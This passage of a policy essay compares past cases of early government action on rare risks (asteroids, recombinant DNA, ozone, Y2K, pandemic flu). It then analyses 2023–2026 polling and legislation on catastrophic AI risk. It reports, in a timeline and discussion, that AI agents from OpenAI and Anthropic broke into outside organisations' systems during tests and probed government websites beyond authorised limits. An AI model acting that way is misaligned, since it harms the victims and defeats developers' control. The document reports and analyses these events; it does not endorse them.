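yearly risk from undiscovered objects ≈ (1 − *f*) × *r*

With *r* at one in 500,000 and *f* at 0.9, the remaining risk is about one in five million. If astronomers find an object on a collision course, governments may have decades to deflect it. Unlike most prevention, the search also gives officials a result to report every year, the number of asteroids found, even if none ever comes near.

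### A second goal without money

By 2003 the search was going well enough for NASA to convene a team on smaller objects, which are much more numerous. In 2005 Congress set a new goal of finding 90% of objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. One of these could destroy a large city and much of the region around it.

Congress provided no money for the new goal. The search made little progress for years, according to Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019). Astronomers had found about 40% of the objects by January 2019. By April 2025 the share was about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that pace, reaching 90% would take more than fifty years, though this is a rough figure because astronomers have to estimate how many objects remain.

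NASA's best chance of reaching the goal sooner is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that should do so after 10 to 12 years of operation. Funding problems raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the planned launch from 2026 to 2028.

The money for asteroid defence did eventually grow. The table gives selected amounts, some of them requests by NASA rather than final budgets.

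| Budget year | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2010 | $3–5 million a year | Searching for large asteroids |
| 2011 (request) | $20.4 million | More searching, partly for asteroids that astronauts could visit |
| 2014 (request) | $40 million | More searching, partly for an asteroid to move into orbit around the Moon |
| 2019 | about $150 million | A spacecraft to test deflection |
| 2024 | $296.7 million | NEO Surveyor ($255.7 million) |
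| 2026 (request) | $304.2 million | NEO Surveyor ($266.3 million) |

Casey Dreier, a space policy specialist at the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, argues that the programme gained money when it became useful to something NASA already wanted, not because of frightening events. The case for asteroid defence had not changed in decades, he wrote in the society's *The Space Advocate* (2023), and "saving humanity wasn't enough". The increases of 2011 and 2014 supported plans for astronauts, and the deflection test gave work to a large laboratory in Maryland whose other spacecraft projects were ending. In September 2022 that test changed an asteroid's orbit for the first time.

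The Chelyabinsk airburst is the best challenge to Dreier's account. On 15 February 2013, an object about 18 metres across, which nobody had detected, exploded 23 kilometres above the Russian city with the force of 30 atomic bombs. The blast injured more than 1,000 people, many of them with glass from broken windows. Two months later, NASA asked for twice as much money to search for asteroids. But agencies usually prepare their budgets well before publishing them, and NASA linked the increase to its plan to capture an asteroid. The airburst may have made the request easier to defend without causing it.

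Congress has also sometimes provided more money than NASA requested. The NEO Surveyor project needed $170 million for 2023, but NASA's leaders, short of money for other planetary missions, asked for only $40 million. Congress provided $90 million, according to Popular Science.

### Public priority and the scare of 2025

Americans give asteroid defence a higher priority than NASA does in its budget. In a Pew Research Center (2023) survey of 10,329 adults, 60% called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA, a larger share than for any other goal on the list and almost the same as the 62% in 2018. Only 12% said the same about sending astronauts to the Moon. NASA spent about 0.5% of its 2023 budget on asteroid defence and several billion dollars on returning astronauts to the Moon.

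Pew Research Center was measuring concern, though, and asteroids don't appear among the answers when people are asked to name the most important problem. Politicians could therefore expect broad approval for the programme but very little pressure to expand it. Because the 60% figure held steady, it can't explain why spending rose forty-fold in fifteen years.

An asteroid called 2024 YR4 caused a real scare in early 2025. Astronomers had discovered it in the last days of 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to destroy a city. The Space Review reports that its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 rose above 1%, although such figures usually fall to zero within days. The chance peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and was negligible a week later.

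A rise like that is less ominous than it sounds. Early observations leave a long line of places where the asteroid could be on the day. If the line has length *L* and crosses the Earth, whose diameter is *D*, and if every point on it is equally likely, then:

chance of impact ≈ *D* / *L*

The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so a 1% chance of impact corresponds to a line of possible asteroid positions about 1.3 million kilometres long. Each new observation shortens the line, which raises the chance as long as the Earth is still on it. Once the line no longer reaches the Earth, the chance drops to zero. Most asteroids that pass through a 3% chance will therefore go on to miss. An official who publishes every update will raise many false alarms, but waiting until the odds are high would use up time that a deflection mission needs.

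The scare had little visible effect on spending. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), published that May, shows asteroid defence rising slightly above its 2024 level while planetary science as a whole falls by almost a third. A spending bill summarised in August by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2025) contained $341 million for asteroid defence. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* shows that NEO Surveyor received $300 million in the final budget, 13% more than the White House had requested. But Congress gave planetary science overall 34% more than requested, so the asteroid programme did not get special treatment.

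Projected spending falls to $81 million in 2028, mostly because NEO Surveyor should be finished by then. Excluding the telescope, the programme would receive about $38 million in 2026 and $44 million in 2028. The wider outlook is also uncertain, as the administration has requested 23% less for all of NASA in 2027 than the 2026 level, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026).

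Staffing at NASA's planetary defence office has barely changed since 2014, when the NASA Office of Inspector General found one executive in charge of the programme. In May 2025 one full-time civil servant, with one contractor, oversaw the office. The asteroid Apophis, about 340 metres across, will pass within 20,000 miles of the Earth in April 2029 and will be visible to the naked eye. The 2026 budget request would have ended the mission that NASA was considering sending to it.

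### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the risks better.

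About 150 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on how dangerous each experiment seemed. For the riskier ones, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made similar precautions a condition of its grants in June 1976. Congress considered several bills the next year but passed none.

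The scientists' own pause drew the attention of journalists and officials, although nobody had fallen ill and there was no indicator to watch. Bosso points out that defenders of the research made the familiar argument that its benefits were immediate and its risks largely theoretical. But they were less able to block safeguards than the pesticide industry had been, because hardly any companies yet depended on the technique. The main drawback was a delay of some months for a small number of laboratories.

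The organisms feared at the Asilomar conference never appeared, and officials began relaxing the rules within a few years. Most of the early experiments were probably much safer than the participants had thought. If so, the absence of a disaster is little evidence that the precautions worked. Asilomar is still good evidence that experts can get precautions adopted quickly, although agreement was easier because the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda.

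### The ozone layer

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would cause more skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses grew and manufacturers resisted further controls.

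In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen drastically every spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. Later amendments replaced the cut with a complete phase-out. The newsletter The Option Space reports that every country has ratified the agreement and that use of ozone-depleting substances has fallen 98% since 1990.

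The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole gets more credit for the ozone treaties than the timing justifies. Governments signed the Vienna Convention, the framework for the later Montreal Protocol, in March 1985, two months before British scientists published the discovery, yet AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists the convention among the discovery's results. When negotiators met in Montreal in 1987, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. The decisive measurements came out about two weeks after the protocol was signed.

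The Option Space argues that the ozone hole had such an effect only because institutions and support for controls were already in place. The United Nations Environment Programme had built the institutions. The chemical company DuPont had moved from opposing controls to supporting them because it expected to sell substitutes, and the Reagan administration, usually hostile to regulation, supported a strong treaty. The agreement also began with modest cuts that governments could tighten later, so they did not have to agree at once on how bad the problem was.

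Damage to the ozone layer had begun by 1987, so governments were responding to existing damage as well as a forecast. They still acted decades before the worst harm to health would have appeared.

### The year-2000 problem

Programmers had long saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Banks could have miscalculated interest, and equipment that depended on dates could have failed in power stations or hospitals. People knew exactly when the failures would occur, which is true of almost no other catastrophic risk.

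Engineers could also see the problem in advance by setting a computer's clock forward. Some failures happened early without any testing. In the late 1990s a grocery business in Michigan sued its supplier because its tills kept crashing when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

President Clinton appointed a council to coordinate American work on the Year 2000 computer problem in February 1998. That October, Congress passed a law to ease companies' fear of being sued if they shared information about faults in their systems. A congressional subcommittee publicly graded agencies on their progress. The US Commerce Department put total American spending at about $100 billion. Businesses paid most of it, which is remarkable for a precaution, but each company was protecting its own payroll and sales as well as the public.

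Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Critics noticed that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less than the United States and also had few serious failures, and they concluded that much of the American spending was wasted. Some of it probably was, but the comparison is not entirely fair because countries that started late relied less on computers and could use repairs that others had already worked out. A company that found thousands of faulty dates in its own programs also had direct evidence that the work was necessary.

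### The influenza plan of 2005

By the autumn of 2005, H5N1 bird flu had killed about half of the roughly 120 people known to have caught it. President Bush had read a history of the 1918 influenza pandemic that summer and pressed his staff for a plan. On 1 November he announced a national strategy and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Congress provided about $6.1 billion over the following months, mostly for vaccines, factories to make them and stocks of antiviral drugs.

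It was a large sum for a pandemic that had not started, and it fits DeLeo's account of slowly accumulating cases. But Hurricane Katrina had flooded New Orleans two months earlier, and the administration could hardly risk another failure to prepare, so the timing may have mattered more than the low case count.

Most of the money for bird flu came as a single emergency payment, so preparedness programs had to compete for funds again once bird flu left the news. Federal grants to help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies fell from more than $900 million in 2003 to about $675 million by 2020, before adjusting for inflation. In 2009 the government handed out tens of millions of protective masks from the national stockpile to fight swine flu. It never fully replaced them, and doctors and nurses ran short of masks in the spring of 2020.

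The plan did have lasting results, including American factories that could make flu vaccine with newer methods. Such factories last without much attention from politicians. But masks expire and trained staff leave, so a government has to keep paying to replace them, even in years when few people are worried.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares the six cases at about the time governments acted. Polls rarely measured salience for these dangers, so the last column is a rough judgement.

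| Case | Visible substitute for a disaster | Fixed deadline | Expert agreement | Cost to industry | Sponsor inside government | Public salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Comet impacts on Jupiter, later Chelyabinsk | Only targets for the search | Strong | None; some firms gained contracts | Members of Congress, later NASA | Very low |
| Recombinant DNA | None, apart from the scientists' own pause | No | Strong on the need for caution, weak on the size of the risk | Almost none | National Institutes of Health | Low |
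| Ozone layer | The Antarctic ozone hole | No | Strong on the chemistry, incomplete on the hole | Considerable, but substitutes were in prospect | Environmental officials and diplomats | Moderate |
| Year 2000 | Early failures and tests with clocks set forward | Yes | Strong on the fault, weak on its consequences | Very high | A presidential council | High by 1999 |
| Influenza plan | Bird flu deaths in Asia and the memory of 1918 | No | Strong that a pandemic would come, none on when | Low; manufacturers gained contracts and legal protection | The president and health officials | Moderate for a few months |
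| Nanotechnology | None | No | Weak | Low | Officials in charge of nanotechnology research | Very low |

All six cases had a sponsor inside government, but this is not very informative, because no government programme can begin unless some official wants it. The costs to industry are more informative. By the time governments acted, no powerful industry expected to lose heavily from early action in any of the six cases. Companies paid a great deal to prepare for the year 2000, but inaction would have cost many of them more. DuPont, which had opposed limits on CFCs, had come to support them.

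Governments have moved much more slowly on global warming, DeLeo's third subject, than they did on ozone. Global warming has had strong expert agreement, sponsors in many governments and a long list of indicators, but fossil fuel companies and their customers stood to lose from large cuts in emissions. Climate policy is also a far bigger task than replacing a few chemicals, so opposition from industry can't fully explain the slower pace.

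Most of these programmes began while few people were thinking about the danger, so widespread public attention was not necessary. This is encouraging for experts who can reach officials directly. At Asilomar and in Montreal, experts did not have to agree on how large the risk was to agree on a first step that they could later relax or strengthen.

Only the year-2000 problem had a deadline that nobody could postpone. Governments can set their own deadlines, but a deadline alone seems to achieve little. NASA roughly met its 2008 target for finding asteroids but missed its 2020 target by a wide margin. The second task was much harder, and Congress set the target without funding the work.

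In several cases, a visible problem that stood in for the feared disaster helped prompt action, but such a substitute can also make people worry about the wrong danger. AI Impacts suggests that mad cow disease contributed to European opposition to genetically modified crops in the late 1990s, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic modification.

The largest weakness of any such comparison is that governments acted in all six cases. Suppose experts warn of 100 dangers and governments act early on ten. All ten have a sponsor in government, but so do 60 of the other 90. A danger with a sponsor then has a 14% chance of early action (10 out of 70), only slightly above the 10% for all dangers, even though every success had a sponsor. Some real failures also had support inside government. Richard Clarke was a determined sponsor of action against terrorism at the White House before September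 2001, and the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which a later section covers, had both expert and official support.

Six cases would be too few to show that a feature is essential, even if picked at random. If 39% of all successful early actions lacked a given feature, there would still be a 5% chance that six random ones all had it (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). With six features to compare, one could easily look essential by chance.

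The Option Space deals with part of the problem by including crises that produced no treaty. It compares the reactor accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which had the same severity rating. Chernobyl led to two binding conventions within five months, while Fukushima led only to a non-binding plan. However, the paper's cases were chosen partly because people who work on AI policy often cite them, and famous cases are unlikely to be typical. It also names five conditions that favour a treaty, which is a lot to infer from a handful of crises. One of these conditions is harm that crosses borders, which isn't necessary for a government to act alone, as the United States did on influenza.

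A sample of famous cases probably leaves out many successes too. If an inspector closes a dangerous factory before anything happens, historians have little reason to write about it. A better test would start with a list of dangers compiled in advance, such as the first edition of Britain's national risk register in 2008, and follow every entry, including those that governments ignored and those that never caused harm.

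## Attention to advanced AI risks up to late 2026

Some AI researchers and company leaders believe that future AI systems could escape human control and kill or permanently disempower humanity, while others think this is very unlikely. No such disaster has happened, so polls on AI measure public attention to a possible catastrophe before anyone knows whether it will occur.

The polls are hard to interpret because AI also poses more ordinary risks. Someone who says they are worried about AI may be thinking of their job, their electricity bill or a global catastrophe, and many questions do not separate the three.

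### Concern about losing control of AI

A few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, 61% of Americans told pollsters they believed AI could threaten civilisation (Reuters, *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). In later Reuters/Ipsos polls, 58% of respondents said in August 2025 that AI could threaten the future of humankind, and 62% of voters said in October 2026 that it could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk.

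The wording varied and the last poll covered only voters, so differences of a few points mean little. But AI systems became far more capable over those three years, and a large rise in concern would probably have shown up despite the changes in wording.

People can easily agree that AI "could" threaten civilisation, because even someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand can honestly say so. Fewer people agree with stronger statements. In a Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters in early March 2026, 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI will eventually take control of humans, and 47% were not very or not at all concerned.

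Other survey questions are too vague to show whether people expect a catastrophe. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% of respondents expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people will ultimately not be able to control. Respondents could equally have been thinking of human extinction, fake videos or a collapse in office work.

In the same month, August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens which dangers were most likely to cause human extinction and let them choose up to three. The most common answers were:

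| Possible cause of extinction | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Global warming or climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 16% |
| A volcano, tsunami or other extreme seismic event | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% |
| The bees dying out | 11% |

These answers are compatible with the Reuters/Ipsos results, since a person can consider AI dangerous without ranking it among the three threats most likely to end humanity. But they show how much apparent public alarm depends on whether respondents have to compare AI with other threats.

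The ranking seems partly to reflect how easily people can picture each event. Nuclear weapons and pandemics have both killed large numbers of people, and AI has no comparable history. Familiar images can't fully explain the ranking, though, because films about murderous robots are at least as well known as films about asteroids. Age also made some difference, with 21% of people under 30 choosing AI, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over.

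Most adults also want AI companies to slow down. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC on 24–28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Boston 25 News). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

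In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until it is proved safe. A majority nevertheless expected companies to build superhuman AI.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation and slightly fewer of competing with China, which are both reasons for going faster. But respondents could call every goal important, so the poll doesn't show how much growth or military advantage they would give up.

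### How often AI comes to mind

Very few people mention AI unprompted. Gallup's table of answers to its most-important-problem question has no separate row for AI, and the closest category is "advancement of computers/technology". In the table updated after the September 2026 poll, that category stood at below 0.5% in July and 1% in August and September. An earlier table from Gallup (2026) takes the series back to November 2025. The share also reached 1% in December and April, and it never went higher.

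The category probably includes some people who are thinking of smartphones or social media, and it may miss people who fear losing a job to AI but answer "unemployment". Only 1% named unemployment in September, so even if all of them meant AI, the total would be about 2%, compared with 30% for the government or poor leadership and 13% for the cost of living. Terrorism and the environment were also at 1% each.

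Before the November 2026 congressional elections, pollsters asked about AI in other ways, and the more a question prompted people, the more important AI appeared.

| What respondents had to do | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Rate keeping AI under human control as an extremely or very important task for government | about 80% | AP-NORC, September 2026 |
| Call AI "very important" to their vote | 44% | Pew Research Center (2026), October |
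| Call AI and data centres "crucial" | 23% | CNN voter poll, November 2026 |
| Name the country's most important problem without a list | 1% | Gallup, September 2026 |

The 44% put AI only eleventh of the sixteen issues on Pew's list, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. The economy was first at 84%. AI's rank also depends on which other issues a poll lists. According to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, which summarised reporting by the broadcaster NDTV, a September poll by Emerson placed the regulation of AI directly after immigration and petrol prices.

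Pew also asked voters an open-ended question about election issues. UA.News reports that the economy came first and government ethics second, with 9%. At most 9% therefore named AI, and the share may have been much lower.

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a similar order in an AP-NORC survey, with the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. AI became an election issue in 2026 in the sense that candidates argued about it and many voters said they cared about it when asked, but it was far from being most people's main concern.

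### Jobs, data centres and loss of control

Much of the attention AI gets has little to do with catastrophe. In June 2026, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The share was similar across ages, sexes and levels of education.

Fear for jobs has also grown, though the broad fear of an AI catastrophe apparently has not. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The share who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, close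 to its 2023 level of 40%.

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, are a newer grievance. They use a lot of electricity, and in the August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll 61% of Americans were concerned about how much electricity AI needed. In Pew's election survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8% liked them. EconoTimes reports a separate poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community. People can see a building site and a monthly bill for themselves, as they could petrol prices in 2008.

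CNN's question combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many of the 23% had catastrophe in mind. The party differences suggest that many did not. In Pew's survey, 54% of voters backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those backing Republicans. Democratic voters were also more likely to dislike leaders who support local data centres (75%, compared with 44% of Republican voters).

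When pollsters ask specifically about AI taking over, the partisan difference reverses. In the Fox News poll, 58% of Republicans were extremely or very concerned that AI will take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. In YouGov's survey, Republicans were also slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI as a probable cause of extinction (18% and 12%), though that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

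If voters cared about AI mainly because they feared losing control, one would expect Republicans to care more than Democrats. Another possible explanation is that opinion became more partisan between the Fox News poll in March and the autumn. By the autumn, President Trump, a Republican, had come out against slowing AI down, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

A person can hold several of these worries at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity, and said he could not control what happens. A pollster could count him as worried about jobs or about extinction, depending on the question.

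Critics of the debate about AI catastrophe also argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as repeating racial or gender bias in its decisions. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a source of present harm or a source of benefits, then asked how concerned they were about various risks.

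Headlines about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. They were throughout much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. This matches the surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic, in which people who became more worried about the virus did not become less worried about the climate.

The experiments are good evidence against the claim that fear of one AI risk reduces a person's concern about another. They can't rule out distraction in newsrooms and legislatures, where space and time are limited. They also measured concern shortly after people had read a few headlines, not after years of hearing about AI.

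### Whether arguments can raise concern

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, measured people's views before and after they heard roughly an hour of the argument that AI could end in catastrophe. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments.

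Audience members answered the same questions anonymously before and after. For one question, they estimated the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

| How much they had previously heard about the subject | People | Gave a higher probability afterwards | Gave a lower one | Average change |
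|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about it before.) Overall, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

The average estimate rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The headline result, a rise in the median from 50% to 70%, exaggerates the change. Respondents chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median jumped by 20 points when the median answer moved up one range.

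The audience was also very unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk on a book with that title, and nearly half said they already knew a lot about the subject or were experts. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed with the same sentence, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. When researchers asked AI experts a similar probability question in 2023, the median answer was 5%.

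There was no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker helped write the study. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits.

People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most, as one would expect if the talk gave them a story they hadn't been able to construct themselves. But this group had only fifteen people, and nobody asked them again a month later. The study also relied on direct questions, so it can't show whether they thought of AI more often after they went home.

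### From ChatGPT to the disclosures of 2026

After ChatGPT appeared, the case for worrying about AI catastrophe rested on forecasts and expert opinion. That changed in the summer of 2026, when companies disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) had done things nobody had authorised.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems |
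| May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| November 2023 | The United Kingdom hosts the first international summit on AI safety |
| September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish their book, and California's governor signs a law on catastrophic risk from AI |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, discloses an attack on its systems, and OpenAI finds that its own agents probably carried it out during a test |
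| July 2026 | The AI company Anthropic discloses that its models broke into the systems of three organisations during badly configured tests |
| August 2026 | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports on the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part |
| September 2026 | OpenAI says that its agents also probed American government websites, and pauses much of the work on its most capable models |

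People who worry about AI have long debated whether a limited incident could serve as a warning shot by raising concern about a larger disaster. The events of July were a plausible candidate. The agents acted outside the limits their developers had set, as warnings about loss of control had described, and the companies confirmed it. But the victims were organisations rather than people who could be interviewed on television, and an intrusion into a company's servers looks much like any other computer crime.

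### Polls before and after July 2026

Monthly polls show little sign that the disclosures changed public opinion. Gallup's July poll ran from the 1st to the 19th (Gallup 2026), and OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on the 20th, so the 1% readings in August and September came after the disclosure. They were the only two consecutive months at 1% in the series, but in a sample of a thousand, the rise from below 0.5% could mean one to fourteen more respondents.

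Chance alone could also explain it. The share was 1% in two of the nine months up to July. If every month had a two-in-nine chance of rounding up to 1%, two such months in a row would happen about 5% of the time ((2/9)² ≈ 0.05). So a small real increase is quite possible, but not a large one. By comparison, mentions of terrorism went from almost nothing to 46% in the first poll after the attacks of September 2001.

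Views on the speed of AI development also look much the same on either side of July.

| Poll | Date | AI is moving too fast |
|---|---|---|
| Pew | February 2026 | 63% |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026 | 71% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 64% |

The February figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and the May figure from Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The three pollsters used different samples and wording, so the apparent rise and fall is probably not real.

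The results are not directly comparable because Pew offered "not sure", which 16% chose, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC results gave an opinion. Without the people who were not sure, the share saying "too quickly" in February becomes 75% (63 out of 84), and concern seems to have fallen by ten points by September. But unsure people may well choose "about right" when they have to choose, which would produce the same difference without anyone changing their mind. The safest conclusion is that there was no large increase in concern.

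Fear of job loss did rise in 2026, but the rise can't be attributed to the disclosures either. Saad compares workers' answers with those from a year earlier, and in June more than half of Americans were already worried about jobs in their household. The attack on Hugging Face gave workers such as truck drivers and accountants no new reason to expect to lose their jobs.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) could be the start of a better test. It reports two surveys that asked the same core questions about AI, the first of 1,330 adults in February and March and the second of 1,320 in June and July. The second survey ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI identified its agents, so both surveys provide a baseline. A third with identical questions could show what had changed since.

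News coverage and web searches respond faster than monthly polls. The Associated Press, Reuters and other large news organisations covered the disclosures, and the AP's report on its September poll described the risk of AI evading human control as "emerging as a more pressing concern". That was a journalist's judgement, and the poll had no earlier result for comparison. Counting stories about loss of control before and after July would test it, but no such count seems to be public yet.

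Search counts would need even more careful interpretation, because most people who type "AI" into a search engine are probably looking for a chatbot, so the total would mainly measure interest in using one. Searches for a phrase about AI escaping control would be a better measure of attention to the risk, though not all of them would come from worry.

Public attention may also have risen briefly and fallen again between polls. In the field experiment by King and colleagues, extra news stories increased discussion of a subject on Twitter for less than a week. A similar burst after 20 July would have ended before Gallup began its August interviews. The polls can therefore rule out a large and lasting change in salience, but not several days of intense public discussion.

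### Attention from governments

Officials have given AI far more attention than its place in Gallup's table would suggest. Stanford University's AI Index counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, 21% more than in 2023. American states passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 the year before. These counts include topics such as fake election videos and facial recognition, so they measure attention to AI in general rather than to catastrophic risk.

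Some of the early attention was specifically about catastrophe. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified about the dangers of AI to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and that December senators held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios". Britain and the United States both founded government institutes for AI safety at about the time of the British summit. Peters and Hogwood preferred to measure official attention by the creation of new organisations, and the institutes qualify by that measure. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, though the institutes continued to test advanced models.

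California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. The new law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

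The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could pose "systemic risk". The act's accompanying code of practice lists loss of human control as one such risk. Most of the act covers more ordinary dangers, such as biased hiring software. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the duties on these ordinary dangers until December 2027 or later, so official attention to AI's everyday harms does not always grow from year to year.

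All these laws preceded the disclosures of July 2026. The responses over the next few months were quick but mostly voluntary. A senator opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. On 25 September the United States announced that it and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that cannot be enforced in court. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee safety.

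The accord came only about two weeks after Trump had dismissed the idea of guardrails on AI, and he continued to oppose a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. The incidents may have made some agreement hard to avoid, but executives of the leading companies had also begun calling for restraint that month, and elections were approaching in which data centres had become a prominent issue. It is not possible to tell from the timing alone how much each of these contributed.

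Officials do not appear to have acted on AI because they believed it was voters' top priority. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports an April survey in which senior congressional staff chose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the November elections. Inflation and the cost of living led with 93%, and 6% chose AI and data centres, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican staff. The survey took place three months before the disclosures, but after several states had passed laws on AI.

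## Whether past patterns predict attention to AI risks

Most of the evidence on how attention to rare dangers rises and falls comes from terrorism, floods and pandemics. Applying the same patterns to AI assumes that AI resembles those dangers. The table lists predictions about AI based on six patterns and compares them with events up to late 2026.

| Pattern | Prediction for AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
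| People worry about a rare danger when asked, but seldom think of it | Most people express concern, and few name AI as the top problem | Borne out |
| Incidents that hurt few people have little lasting effect on polls | Polls barely move after the disclosures of July 2026 | Borne out, in one case |
| A shock raises salience at once, and more than half of the rise is gone within about a year | The same happens after a deadly AI incident | Untested |
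| Long quiet periods lower concern | Concern falls while no disaster happens | Untested |
| Governments act only after a disaster | No laws on catastrophic AI risk before one | Contradicted |
| A crisis produces substantial laws only if proposals and supporters are ready | Where nobody has prepared, the response is quick but weak | Consistent so far |

The first prediction was easy to get right, because few people name any danger that isn't currently hurting many Americans. Predicting a result after seeing the polls is also less impressive than predicting it beforehand.

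Poll results hardly changed after July 2026, but a single episode can't show why. People may not have cared about intrusions that injured nobody, or they may not have heard about them. A deadly incident would give people a reason to care, but they still might not hear about it.

Concern about AI has stayed at around 60% since 2023 instead of falling. But those three years were full of news about AI, so they can't show how concern would change over a long period with little AI news.

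### Whether governments need to see harm first

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to do little until a disaster forces them to. Chatham House, a London policy institute, thinks it will probably take a significant disruption to break the deadlock over global rules for AI.

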